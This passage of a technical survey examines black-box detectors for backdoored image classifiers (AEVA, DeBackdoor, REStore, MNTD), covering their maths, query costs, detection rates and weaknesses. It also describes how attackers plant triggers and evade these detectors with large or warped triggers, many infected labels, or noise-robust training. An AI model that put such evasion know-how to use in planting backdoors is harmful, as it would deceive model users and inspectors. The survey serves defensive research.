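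Guo, Li and Liu prove this for linear models trained with squared error. The poisoned images share a trigger and a label but otherwise vary, so only the trigger's pixels predict the label within the poisoned data. As the number of poisoned images grows, the weights on all other pixels become negligible compared with those on the trigger's pixels. A linear model's gradient with respect to its input points along its weight vector, so every step of the search changes the same pixels in the same proportions, and nearly all of the perturbation ends up on the trigger's pixels. The proof takes the limit in which poisoned images far outnumber clean ones, but in the experiments they made up about 10% of the training data.

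A second proof covers kernel regression, which predicts by averaging the training labels, weighted by how similar each training image is to the input. Guo, Li and Liu hope that the result carries over to deep networks, because theoretical work on the neural tangent kernel treats an infinitely wide network as a form of kernel regression. However, their proof uses a simpler kernel and establishes only that the perturbation outside the trigger tends to zero in expectation. A pixel raised by 0.3 in half of the images and lowered by 0.3 in the rest also has an expected change of zero. Similarly, in one case of the proof, which they consider rare, each pixel outside the trigger moves to its average value over the dataset. Those changes cancel across images but can be large in any one of them. AEVA measures perturbations image by image, so it relies on the perturbation being concentrated on the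 trigger in individual images, which the proof does not establish.

The evidence for deep networks is experimental. Guo, Li and Liu trained a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger, a 4×4 square covering 1.6% of the image, and reached an ASR of 99.87%. They then computed perturbations towards the target label and towards a clean label, and only the perturbation towards the target label had a sharp spike. They call this the adversarial singularity phenomenon. *Attack To Defend Exploiting Adversarial Attacks for Detecting Poisoned Models* (Fares, 2024) relies on a related effect. Its detector measures a model's sensitivity to adversarial perturbations of a fixed size, which was higher in poisoned models than in benign ones.

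### Estimating a gradient from labels

AEVA borrows its search procedure from an attack. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to build an adversarial example for a model that returns only labels. To move a ship into the class "truck", the search first mixes the ship x with a clean photograph x′ of a truck:

(1 − α)·x + α·x′

At α = 0 the label is "ship" and at α = 1 it is "truck". Binary search finds an α at which the label changes, and ten queries narrow it down to within 0.001.

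At that point the defender adds N small random changes u to the image and records S = +1 whenever the model answers "truck" and S = −1 whenever it does not. If S̄ is the average of these values, the estimate of the gradient is

g ≈ (1/N) Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)·uᵢ

In a two-pixel image, suppose that raising the first pixel gives "truck" and lowering it does not, while both changes to the second pixel give "truck". The four values of S are +1, −1, +1 and +1, with an average of 0.5. The second pixel's contributions cancel, and the estimate is (0.5, 0), which correctly points towards a higher first pixel. Far from the boundary, all four answers would be the same, so every S would equal the average and the estimate would be zero. Subtracting the average, S̄, is the correction that B3D's published algorithm leaves out. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that it reduces the variance when the answers split unevenly.

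The search then takes a step along the estimated gradient into the region the model labels "truck", moves back towards the original ship image until it meets the boundary, and repeats. The final perturbation is the difference between the last image and the original. To account for the penalty on |μ|, Guo, Li and Liu divide the estimated gradient by the sum of its absolute values. This changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so it does not make the perturbation sparser. Any concentration in the perturbation must therefore come from the model.

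AEVA estimates each gradient from 200 random changes, which is few for an image with thousands of values. With N changes in d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is about 1/√(1 + πd/2N); a perfect estimate would give 1. The cosine is about 0.20 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 0.10 for a TinyImageNet image, which has 12,288. The search depends on these errors cancelling over many steps.

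Stopping early would hurt the detector because the difference from the original image starts out as the mixed-in photograph, which covers the whole picture and has no spike at the trigger. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report a median distance from the original of 2.53 after 1,000 queries, 0.41 after 5,000 and 0.21 after 20,000. After 1,000 queries, the difference would presumably still be mostly the mixed-in photograph.

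### From spikes to a verdict

To measure the spike, AEVA divides the absolute values of a perturbation by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The largest resulting value is the adversarial peak. A perturbation spread evenly over a 32×32 greyscale image has a peak of about 0.001, and one spread evenly over a 4×4 patch has a peak of 0.0625.

One image is not enough to judge a class. In a sample of 1,000 perturbations on their ResNet-44, Guo, Li and Liu found that 47% of the peaks for the target label fell within the range of the clean labels. They explain that some images are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations anyway, so the search can find a way into the target class that does not use the trigger. Their remedy is to take the largest peak over several images. If each image independently has a probability of 0.47 of staying within the clean range, then six images all stay within it with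 probability

0.47⁶ ≈ 0.011

so six images would expose the target label about 99% of the time. The introduction to the paper puts the chance that one image exceeds the clean range at "around 60%", but 1 − 0.47 is 53%. The discrepancy matters little, since a 60% chance would lower the six-image failure rate from 1.1% to 0.4%.

The assumption of independence is a more serious problem, because all six images go through the same network with the same trigger. If that network happens not to produce spikes, more images will not help. The figure of 0.47 also comes from a single model. With 40 independent images, the chance of missing a target label would be less than one in a trillion, yet AEVA failed on 13.3% of the CIFAR-10 models with BadNets triggers. The calculation does not account for models in which AEVA also flagged a clean class, which may explain some of those failures. It also holds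 the clean range fixed, although taking the largest of many peaks raises the scores of clean classes too.

The published algorithm goes slightly beyond a simple maximum. For each candidate class c, it works as follows:

1. It computes a perturbation towards c for each of the 40 images in every other class.
2. It keeps the largest peak from each of those classes.
3. It adds these largest peaks together to get the score of c.

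The MAD test then compares the scores of all classes and flags any class with an anomaly index above 4. In the guide to their code, *Detecting Backdoors in Black-box Neural Networks via Adversarial Extreme Value Analysis* (2022), Guo, Li and Liu give the scores for a CIFAR-10 model with a 4×4 trigger. The target label scores 0.145, and the nine clean classes score between 0.053 and 0.093. The target label has an anomaly index of 8.4, and the highest index among the clean classes is 2.7. AEVA would have flagged that clean class too if it had used Neural Cleanse's threshold of 2.

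The choice of threshold therefore matters. Guo, Li and Liu chose it using a held-out set of infected and benign models, which the defender they describe doesn't have. A defender can adopt their value of 4, which worked on three datasets and five architectures, but the researchers trained all of those models themselves in much the same way. Someone with a single model of a different type can't check whether 4 is still the right value.

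AEVA also gives the defender less evidence for a positive result than B3D does. B3D returns a trigger that the defender can test by pasting it onto fresh images. AEVA returns a score and a map of where the perturbations concentrate. The map indicates where to look for a trigger, but the defender has no trigger to test.

### An estimate of the query cost

Neither the paper nor the guide to the code gives a total number of queries. If AEVA runs as published, the total is

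queries = queries per image × images per class × classes × (classes − 1)

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright needed between 5,000 and 10,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10 for targeted perturbations about as small as those of white-box attacks. At 5,000 queries per image and 40 images per class, the totals are:

| Dataset | Classes | Perturbations to compute | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3,600 | 18 million |
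| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 396,000 | 2 billion |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 1,592,000 | 8 billion |

The CIFAR-10 figure is of the same order as the rough estimate for B3D. But the number of queries AEVA needs grows with the square of the number of classes, because the algorithm pairs every class with every other. Larger images probably also need more queries each, since on ImageNet HopSkipJumpAttack had not converged after 25,000. Testing all 480 TinyImageNet models at this rate would take almost four trillion queries, so Guo, Li and Liu almost certainly used fewer steps or fewer images than assumed here.

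Even the CIFAR-10 total of 18 million queries would be hard to reach on a commercial service. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright mention that Google's image recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time, a rate at which that total would take about seven days. They add that a service may treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud and block them. AEVA sends such queries to estimate gradients, using 200 nearly identical copies of an image at a time.

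### Detection rates

For each of the three datasets, Guo, Li and Liu trained 240 infected and 240 benign models. They split the infected models equally among four attacks. The "watermark" attack blends a 4×4 square into the image at a strength of 0.1, and the "invisible" attack is a published method that hides its trigger in faint changes. AEVA's result on an infected model counts as correct only if it flags the target label and no other class.

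| Models | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected with BadNets | 86.7% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Infected with a watermark | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Infected by label-consistent poisoning | 93.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Infected with an invisible trigger | 93.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| All infected models | 91.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Benign models | 95.4% | 97.5% | 99.2% |

Each attack has 60 models per dataset, so the lowest accuracy, 86.7%, means 52 were classified correctly. AEVA raised 11 false alarms on the 240 benign CIFAR-10 models. Results improve with the number of classes, perhaps because an outlier test has a steadier baseline with 100 or 200 clean scores than with nine.

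These are good results for a detector that uses only predicted labels. B3D, judged by the same strict rule, identified only the target label in about 87% of its backdoored CIFAR-10 models, even though it had access to every class probability. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different triggers and networks.

Guo, Li and Liu describe AEVA's performance as comparable to that of two white-box detectors, Neural Cleanse and DL-TND, the second of which is designed for defenders with little data. That is accurate for Neural Cleanse, which did better than AEVA on most CIFAR-10 attacks and worse on most attacks on the larger datasets. But DL-TND was more accurate than AEVA on all twelve combinations of dataset and attack. The gap was widest for BadNets on CIFAR-10, where DL-TND was wrong on 0.8% of models and AEVA on 8.5%.

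The threshold explains only part of that gap. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen infected model gets a higher index than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, AEVA reached 0.930 and DL-TND 0.999, so no threshold on AEVA's index would have cleanly separated the infected models from the benign ones.

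### Larger triggers, more targets and less data

The peak shrinks as the trigger grows, because the perturbation spreads over more pixels. Enlarging the trigger from 4×4 to 14×14 lowers the peak of an evenly spread perturbation by a factor of 12. On TinyImageNet, Guo, Li and Liu found that AEVA was at least 71.7% accurate for triggers smaller than 14×14 but could not identify the target label for larger ones. A 14×14 square covers less than 5% of a TinyImageNet image.

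Like every detector that compares classes with one another, AEVA works less well when several labels are infected. On a CIFAR-10 model with separate 2×2 triggers for different labels, its detection accuracy was at least 78.3% with fewer than three infected labels and fell with three or more. All-to-all attacks are an extreme case, and Popovic and colleagues point out that such attacks break the assumption of a single outlier.

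An attacker can also weaken the spike by planting several triggers for the same label. AEVA identified 81.7% of TinyImageNet models with two 4×4 square triggers in different places, and 48.3% of those with three. Guo, Li and Liu then redefined the peak as the sum of the five largest values instead of the single largest, which raised the figures to 93.3% and 88.3%, with no loss on clean models. They made this change after seeing the attack, and their main results use the single largest value.

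AEVA can work with limited clean data. On TinyImageNet, its performance levelled off at 32 images per class. In a separate test, it detected most BadNets models when source images came from only 8 of the 200 classes, which would cut queries by a factor of about 25. It raised no false alarms in this test, but Guo, Li and Liu attribute this to lower anomaly indices overall, which also make real backdoors easier to miss. The defender needs at least one image of each class under test, because the search starts from an image of that class.

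The appendix adds two small tests of unusual triggers. On TinyImageNet, AEVA's accuracy was 90.0% to 93.3% for three other trigger shapes, with 30 models each. AEVA also detected all ten CIFAR-10 models with "dynamic" triggers, which are scattered pixels instead of a compact square. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 74%. In most of this literature, a dynamic trigger changes from image to image. This test used three fixed patterns, so it provides little evidence about attacks such as WaNet. Guo, Li and Liu did not test feature-space triggers, which change the style of a whole image. They argue that such a change is easy to see and hard to produce in front of a surveillance camera, and they leave the problem to future work.

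### Are the attacks that escape AEVA easier to notice?

Guo, Li and Liu respond to most of these weaknesses by arguing that an attacker who exploits them gives up stealth. A large solid trigger is visible, a large faint one makes the model fragile, and a model with many infected labels loses accuracy.

To test the claim about fragility, they trained ResNet-44 models on CIFAR-10 with watermarks of different sizes, all blended in at a strength of 0.1, and then added slight random noise to clean images.

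| Size of the watermark | Clean images misclassified after adding noise |
|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.2% |
| 2×2 | 0.24% |
| 4×4 | 1.41% |
| 16×16 | 6.42% |
| Whole image | 67.8% |

This is a strong result for a watermark over the whole image, and it suggests an extra test that needs only labels and one or two queries per image. With a 16×16 watermark, which covers a quarter of the image, the model still classified almost 94% of noisy images correctly, so few users would notice a problem, though a defender who knew the normal rate might.

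The theory behind the claim does not explain these numbers. Guo, Li and Liu reason that if a faint watermark changes the label, the model's output must have a steep slope, so every clean image must lie near the decision boundary. But the slope only has to be steep in the direction of the watermark, and random noise in 3,072 dimensions has hardly any component in a given direction. Fragility to noise may therefore be a side effect of ordinary poisoning, and an attacker who controls training might remove it by adding noisy images with correct labels, much as WaNet does with random warps. Guo, Li and Liu did not test such an attack.

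Guo, Li and Liu's argument about accuracy works better for large label sets than for small ones. On TinyImageNet, infecting more than 14 of the 200 labels reduced accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and an attacker would need to infect far more than 14 to make the outlier test fail. On CIFAR-10, three infected labels are enough, and they accept that the attack is feasible on small datasets. A customer with a single copy of the model can't notice even a 3-point drop, because that requires a clean version of the same model for comparison.

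The visibility of large triggers matters only if a person looks at the inputs, and in an automated system no one may need to. People who do look won't find every sticker or pair of glasses that fills 5% of a photograph suspicious. WaNet is a stronger counterexample, because it warps the entire image in a way that is still hard for people to see. Popovic and colleagues later found that AEVA performed close to chance against it.

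## DeBackdoor: searching a described range of trigger types

AEVA looks for the spike that a small patch leaves in adversarial perturbations, but a warp like WaNet's leaves no spike. DeBackdoor, which Popovic and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2025, has the defender list the kinds of trigger to look for. For each kind, the defender writes a template, which is a formula with free parameters that alters an image. A search then adjusts these parameters to get the highest ASR it can, one target label at a time. The defender flags the model if the search finds a trigger for any label that works on more than 95% of images.

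DeBackdoor reaches this verdict without comparing classes, so a model with a backdoor in every class is no harder to flag than a model with a backdoor in only one. The outlier test in Neural Cleanse, B3D and AEVA fails when many classes are infected.

Popovic and colleagues designed DeBackdoor for a developer who must check a model before deployment, can only query it, has only a few clean samples, and has no other models for comparison.

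The developer has no triggered inputs or backdoored models to learn from, so they have to start from a description of the attack. The attacker may control the architecture and training and plant the backdoor in any way, as long as some trigger that fits a template activates it.

### A success rate that responds to small changes

On 32 images, the ASR moves in steps of about 3 percentage points and, like any count of predicted labels, misses most small improvements to a trigger. DeBackdoor replaces it with a continuous ASR (cASR), which starts from the margin by which the target label wins or loses on each triggered image:

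δ = probability of the target label − highest probability of any other label

cASR = average of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λδ)) over the images

Suppose λ = 10 and the trigger is tested on two images. On the first, the target label gets 0.65 and its closest rival 0.25, so the margin is 0.4 and the image contributes 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−4)) ≈ 0.98. On the second, the target label gets 0.35 and its rival 0.45, so the margin is −0.1 and the image contributes 1 ÷ (1 + e^1) ≈ 0.27. The ASR is 50% and the cASR is about 63%. If a small change to the trigger then narrows the second margin to −0.05, that image contributes 0.38 and the cASR rises to 68%, while the ASR stays at 50%.

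A very large λ turns the cASR into the ordinary ASR, and λ = 0 gives every image a value of 0.5 regardless of the trigger. Popovic and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.9998 between the cASR and the ASR with a well-chosen λ.

Computing the margin requires the probabilities of the target label and the most probable other label, so DeBackdoor needs score access. A defender with label-only access learns only whether the margin is positive, and so can compute only the ordinary ASR. Detection became much worse when Popovic and colleagues raised λ, which brings their measure closer to the ordinary ASR.

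The best value reported in DeBackdoor was λ = 0.6, which does not fit the published formula. The formula's margin is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. With λ = 0.6, the cASR would stay between 35% and 65%, and no model could reach the 95% threshold, yet the paper reports values of up to 99.9%. Perhaps the experiments took the margin from logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, since two logits can easily differ by 10. A defender with score access could still compute that margin, because the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. But this fails if the service rounds one of the probabilities to 0.00.

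### Templates for patches, overlays and warps

| Template | What the search can change |
|---|---|
| Patch | The location, size and shape of the patch, and its pattern |
| Blended | The pattern over the whole image, and how strongly it shows at each pixel |
| Warp | The offsets on the coarse grid from which the attack builds the warp |

The warp template has by far the fewest values to search. Popovic and colleagues try grids of 3×3 to 6×6 points with two offsets per point, which gives 18 to 72 values, while the pattern of an overlay on a 32×32 colour image has 3,072. A warp is therefore easy to search for once the defender has thought of it.

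LIRA's triggers have no simple template because a trained network generates different noise for each image. DeBackdoor searches for a single faint noise pattern to add to all images. This works because models trained on image-specific noise also learn, as a by-product, to respond to fixed patterns. DeBackdoor perfectly separated clean models from those backdoored with WaNet or LIRA, while AEVA and B3D did worse on both attacks.

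For all-to-all attacks, the search uses images from any single source class, because a given trigger sends all images of that class to the same label. Finding a source-specific backdoor takes more computation, because DeBackdoor, like Neural Cleanse, has to try every pair of source and target classes. GTSRB has 43 classes, which make 1,806 pairs. The defender also needs a batch of images from each class instead of one mixed batch.

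Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which scans for known types of threat. DeBackdoor may miss a new type of trigger until somebody writes a template for it. But the templates can catch some attacks they were not written for. For example, the patch template detected c-BaN, an attack in which a network generates many different patches and places them at random.

### The search, step by step

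The search method is simulated annealing, which needs no gradients. It runs as follows for each target label:

1. Draw a random trigger from the template.
2. Make a slightly different trigger. For a patch, this means changing a pixel, moving the patch or altering its shape.
3. Apply the new trigger to the clean images, query the model and compute the cASR.
4. If the cASR has gone up, keep the new trigger. If it has gone down, keep the new trigger anyway with a probability p, and otherwise return to the old one.
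5. Lower the temperature, which controls p, and go back to step 2.

Hill climbing, a search that accepts only improvements, easily gets stuck. Suppose a patch works on 40% of images when placed in the top left corner, 99% in the bottom right, and fewer than 40% anywhere in between. Hill climbing that starts in the top left would never leave it. A search that accepts some worse positions early on can move the patch through the middle and reach the bottom right.

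At step k out of s, the temperature is

T = ε · (1/(k + ε) − 1/(s + ε))

where ε sets how fast it falls. In the standard form of simulated annealing, p = e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in the objective and is negative for a worse trigger. The next table uses an invented ε of 100 and a search of 10,000 steps.

| Step | Temperature | Chance of keeping a trigger that lowers the cASR by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
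| 1 | 0.98 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.081 | 54% |
| 5,000 | 0.0097 | 0.6% |

Popovic and colleagues stress that simulated annealing has mathematical guarantees of reaching the best solution. Those guarantees require enough steps, and 10,000 is far too few here. A 3×3 colour patch whose 27 values are each 0 or 1 has about 134 million possible patterns and can go in 900 places on a 32×32 image.

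The search succeeds because a backdoored model responds to many triggers besides the planted one. On CIFAR-10, the texture of the recovered patches had a similarity of only 0.02 to the attacker's, where 1 is a perfect match and random patterns scored 0.007. The recovered patches still usually had a higher ASR than the originals. Texture similarity was high only on MNIST, at 0.84.

### Images, queries and running time

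Popovic and colleagues found that 32 clean images and 10,000 steps were enough, and that 1,000 steps were enough for WaNet and LIRA. On one V100 GPU, a patch search with 10,000 steps took 66 seconds per label for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, 60 seconds for a vision transformer on GTSRB and 16 seconds for a small network on MNIST. Testing every label in turn would take about 11 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 43 minutes on GTSRB. Testing all 1,806 pairs of labels on GTSRB would take about 30 hours, though a defender with several GPUs can run the searches in parallel.

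With 32 images and 10,000 steps, a search takes 320,000 queries per label, or 3.2 million for a ten-class model. The published algorithm also recomputes the cASR of the current trigger at every step, which doubles the total unless the defender stores the old value. Even without the doubling, 3.2 million queries would take about nine hours at 100 queries a second, though this is a tenth of the rough estimate for B3D. Each additional template requires its own search.

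Thirty-two images are fewer than one per class on GTSRB, and the search uses the same images to improve the trigger and to measure its success. It could therefore find a pattern that works on those 32 images and on few others. Testing the finished trigger on a few hundred fresh images would reveal this and add little to the query count, but a defender who has only 32 images has no others to test on.

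### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022 ("trojan" is another word for "backdoor"). Its dataset has 2,000 clean and backdoored models, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. The backdoored models respond to patches or blended patterns. They are harder to recognise than ordinary poisoned models because their makers built them from clean models and trained them to stay statistically similar to the originals.

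Entrants in the competition had to determine whether a model was backdoored, identify the target label and reconstruct the trigger. Popovic and colleagues report that DeBackdoor did better on all three tasks than AEVA, B3D, three methods with fewer restrictions and all 39 submissions. The best submission used white-box access and a classifier trained on the parameters of 1,000 example models.

DeBackdoor reached an AUROC of 1.0 for blended triggers on all four datasets and for patch triggers on all but MNIST. Each of these results comes from 125 clean and 62 backdoored models.

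DeBackdoor led even though a black-box method has less information than a white-box one. Popovic and colleagues attribute this to the other methods' assumptions, which the competition's models violate. Neural Cleanse assumes that the target class has a much smaller trigger than the other classes. ABS, a white-box method, assumes that a few compromised neurons carry the backdoor. MNTD, which learns from shadow models, assumes that the suspect model resembles them. DeBackdoor assumes only that a trigger with a high ASR exists, which is true of any successful backdoor.

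DeBackdoor attributes its lead over AEVA and B3D to its continuous objective and to annealing's ability to escape from poor solutions. The first reason doesn't explain the lead over B3D, whose loss is already continuous because it uses class probabilities. A more likely cause is the outlier test that B3D and AEVA share with Neural Cleanse, which fails for all three methods when the target class doesn't stand out.

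The comparison also favours DeBackdoor somewhat, because the method had two advantages that a defender with an unfamiliar model lacks. Popovic and colleagues studied the effect of the batch size, the number of steps and λ on a subset of the competition's models, and their templates cover exactly the two types of trigger the competition used.

DeBackdoor's results were less consistent in a separate experiment on 1,700 models, which included a third type of trigger, a colour filter over the whole image. On GTSRB, it detected 76% of models with source-specific blended triggers and 74% of those with source-specific filters. FreeEagle, a white-box method that needs no clean data, detected 76% and 84% respectively. DeBackdoor still had a higher detection rate than FreeEagle in most of the 24 combinations of dataset and attack.

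DeBackdoor also detected every model with a backdoor that made it misclassify photographs of rams in a green meadow, with no false alarms, while FreeEagle detected 62% of them. None of the published templates describes a meadow, so the search presumably found another pattern with the same effect.

### Patches that redraw a digit

For patches on MNIST, the AUROC fell to 0.9. Some of the competition's MNIST triggers cover 10×10 pixels, so the search has to allow patches that large. An MNIST digit fits in a 20×20 square at the centre of a 28×28 image, so such a patch can overwrite a quarter of the area that holds the digit. The search can then find an apparent trigger in a clean model by drawing a new digit over the old one.

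The triggers that Popovic and colleagues recovered from clean MNIST models support this explanation. They lie mostly in the centre of the image, where the digit is. When the researchers allowed larger patches, the cASR on clean models rose towards 100%.

Some classes are easier to reach this way than others. DeBackdoor identified the correct target label for 94.4% of the patched MNIST models, and every wrong answer was class 8. An 8 shares strokes with several other digits, and a patch that closes the left side of a 3 turns it into an 8. Clean models for the larger datasets also tended towards one class. In the datasets' standard numbering, these were class 75 (skunk) for CIFAR-100 and class 11 (the sign for right of way at the next intersection) for GTSRB.

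A defender therefore has to choose a limit on trigger size. Clean models look backdoored if the limit is too high, but a limit that is too low may exclude the attacker's patch, and detection then depends on whether a smaller trigger also works. The right limit differs between datasets, since a 10×10 patch can change one digit into another but covers only a small part of a 224×224 photograph.

The 95% threshold has a similar problem when a template only approximates the attack. With the fixed-noise template, CIFAR-10 models carrying an all-to-one LIRA backdoor had an average cASR of 75.0%, compared with 15.8% for clean models. The AUROC was 1.0, but a defender using the 95% threshold would have missed many of the backdoored models.

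Popovic and colleagues advise lowering the threshold in such cases. This is safe only for a defender who knows how clean models score. Clean MNIST models averaged 48.1% with the warp template, so a threshold of 50%, which works well for LIRA, would leave hardly any room for error there. A defender with a single model doesn't know these averages and would have to train clean models to obtain them, which the method's constraints rule out.

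### False alarms and natural weaknesses

Whether a trigger found in a clean model is a false alarm depends on what the defender wants to know. Wang and colleagues count something as a backdoor only if somebody planted it, so they treat flagging a clean model as an error. This is the right definition for testing whether a supplier tampered with a model, because a false alarm would accuse an honest company.

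Popovic and colleagues count any functional trigger as a vulnerability, even if nobody planted it. A carmaker has good reason to prefer this broader definition. If a small sticker makes a sign classifier label any sign as a speed limit, an attacker who discovers the sticker can exploit it just as well as one who planted the trigger. But Popovic and colleagues count a trigger found in a clean model against the detector when they calculate AUROC, so the MNIST result understates the detector's performance under their broader definition.

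But the broader definition can't cover every trigger the search finds. If a patch turns a 3 into something that a person would also read as an 8, the model's answer is correct for the altered image. There is no weakness to repair, and an attacker gains nothing over writing an 8. A person could identify these cases by looking at a few triggered images, without any further queries to the model. A corner patch that changes the model's answer but leaves the 3 fully legible would expose a real weakness, whether or not the model is backdoored.

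The target label also helps a defender judge whether a model was tampered with. The competition's organisers chose target labels at random, whereas triggers in clean models concentrate on one class, which for MNIST is class 8. A trigger for class 8 is therefore much weaker evidence of tampering than an equally effective trigger for class 1. The defender could also try the trigger on an independently trained model for the same task. A natural weakness comes from the data and would probably affect both models, while a planted trigger should work only on the suspect one. For common tasks such as recognising traffic signs, a defender who can't train a network could use a public model.

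Some developers watermark a model by training a secret trigger into it, so that they can later prove they own it. As Popovic and colleagues acknowledge, DeBackdoor may flag this trigger because it behaves exactly like a backdoor. The watermark is deliberate but not malicious, and only the defender can decide whether to accept it. An honest supplier could avoid a dispute by disclosing the watermark before the inspection.

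### REStore and rare-event simulation

*REStore* (Le Roux, Kallas and Furon, 2024) also searches for a trigger without gradients, but it uses importance splitting, a method for estimating the probability of very rare events. Finding a working trigger by chance is such an event, because almost no random change to an image activates a backdoor. Importance splitting reaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones.

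Furon (2024), in *Security of AI/ML*, describes a version called the Last Particle algorithm, which he and his co-workers use to test whether random noise can fool a classifier:

1. Draw N random candidates and give each a score for how close it comes to causing the event.
2. Remove the candidate with the lowest score, and make that score the new threshold.
3. Replace it with a fresh random candidate that scores above the threshold.
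4. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches the level at which the event occurs.

Each round removes about 1/N of the remaining possibilities, so if the algorithm stops after m rounds, the event has a probability of about (1 − 1/N)^m. With 100 candidates, it takes about 2,060 rounds to reach a one-in-a-billion event, while plain random sampling would need about a billion draws to see it once. In general, the number of draws needed for plain sampling grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability of the event, while the number of rounds needed for splitting grows in proportion to log(1/p).

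A round usually takes more than one query because new candidates above the threshold are hard to find. In Furon's noise tests on ImageNet classifiers, the algorithm made between about 1,000 and 1,550 calls to the model per image to check for a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁵. Searching for a trigger should take more calls, because a trigger has to work on many images, so each score requires a batch of queries.

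Simulated annealing follows one trigger at a time and sometimes accepts a worse one, whereas splitting keeps a population of triggers and never lowers its threshold. Splitting also estimates how rare working triggers are, which a search for the single best trigger does not do.

Le Roux and colleagues report that REStore can work with logits, probabilities or only the predicted label, so it covers a level of access that DeBackdoor does not. Having only labels is likely to be the hardest case, because nearly all random triggers leave every image's predicted label unchanged, which gives the algorithm little to select on in its first rounds. REStore does not estimate gradients or train additional models. Kallas (2025), in *Backdoors in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that it needs neither the model's weights nor its training set.

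Le Roux and colleagues tested REStore on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CASIA-WebFace, a collection of face photographs. Kallas reports a true positive rate above 95%, a false positive rate below 3% and a running time of about 50 seconds per model. He doesn't break these figures down by dataset, attack or level of access, so readers can't tell from them how well the label-only version performs. His examples include WaNet on digits and on faces, which suggests that the method can handle triggers other than patches.

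REStore also uses the recovered trigger to clean incoming images while the model is running. Le Roux and colleagues say that this purification performs nearly as well as more complex defences. Purification is harder than detection for the search, because if it finds a working trigger in one corner of an image and the attacker's patch is in another, removing the trigger it found leaves the patch in place.

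## Detectors trained on other models: MNTD, BProm and ArcGen

DeBackdoor and REStore start searching only when the suspect model arrives. Detectors that learn from shadow models do most of their work beforehand, on models that the defender has trained, and some then need only ten queries to the suspect. They share a recipe:

1. Train many shadow models for the suspect's task, some on clean data and some with backdoors that the defender plants.
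2. Send the same set of queries to every shadow model and record the class probabilities that come back.
3. Train a second classifier, called a meta-classifier, to tell from these probabilities whether a model is clean or backdoored.

To test the suspect model, the defender sends it the same queries and passes the answers to the meta-classifier. With ten queries and ten classes, the meta-classifier receives 100 numbers and returns one score. The defender needs score access to the suspect model. As with AEVA, a positive result gives the defender no trigger to test.

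*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach in its detector, MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection). Universal Litmus Patterns, a parallel method published by Soheil Kolouri and colleagues in 2020, also optimises a set of query images together with a classifier. *ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) groups the two methods because both need the internals of the example models during training but only the outputs of the suspect model during detection.

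### How MNTD makes its shadow models and queries

A meta-classifier trained on one kind of backdoor might miss others, so Xu and colleagues plant a different backdoor in every backdoored shadow model. They call this jumbo learning. Each backdoor comes from one formula, which in the notation used above for patches and blended patterns is

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − λ)·x + λ·p)

With λ = 1 this is an ordinary patch, and with a mask of ones everywhere it is a blended attack. For each shadow model, the defender randomly draws a new mask, pattern, strength, target label and share of training images to poison (5% to 50%). On image tasks, one trigger in five covers the whole image, with λ between 0.05 and 0.2. The others are randomly placed squares of 2×2 to 5×5 pixels. A quarter of these squares replace the pixels beneath them, and the rest are blended with the image, with λ between 0.2 and 0.5.

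Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models for most tasks. They gave the defender 2% of the original training set and the attacker a separate 50%. For CIFAR-10, 2% is only 1,000 images, so the clean shadow models were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the attacker's clean models. This low accuracy is acceptable because the shadow models only need to show how a backdoor changes a network's outputs.

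The choice of queries matters because a backdoored model answers most inputs just as a clean one does. MNTD starts with ten images of random noise and adjusts their pixels together with the weights of the meta-classifier, a small two-layer network, to minimise

Σ ℓ(b, M(f(x₁), …, f(x₁₀)))

The sum runs over the shadow models f. The label b is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, M is the meta-classifier, and ℓ is again the cross-entropy loss. To determine how to change each pixel of a query, the defender backpropagates the loss through the meta-classifier and then through the shadow model. The defender owns both models, so query access to the suspect model is enough, whereas in DeepInspect the corresponding gradient passes through the suspect model itself.

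On MNIST, each shadow model took about 12 seconds to train, and the whole preparation took about 14 hours on one graphics card. Testing a suspect model then took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse. Xu and colleagues report good results with as few as 128 clean and 128 backdoored shadow models, though using more improved the results.

They also tried a version that trains only on clean shadow models, so the defender doesn't have to guess anything about the attack. Its meta-classifier learns a score and a threshold together. Training pushes the threshold as high as possible while keeping the scores of nearly all clean models above it, and the defender flags any suspect model that scores below it. The table gives the AUROC of both versions.

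| Task | Trigger | MNTD | MNTD, clean models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Patch | 0.998 | 0.616 |
| MNIST | Blended | 1.000 | 0.5 or less |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 0.920 | 0.640 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 0.955 | 0.738 |
| Spoken commands | Short segment | 0.999 | 0.875 |
| Spoken commands | Blended | 0.998 | 0.859 |
| Household or business, from electricity use | Short segment | 0.981 | 0.944 |
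| Household or business, from electricity use | Blended | 1.000 | 1.000 |
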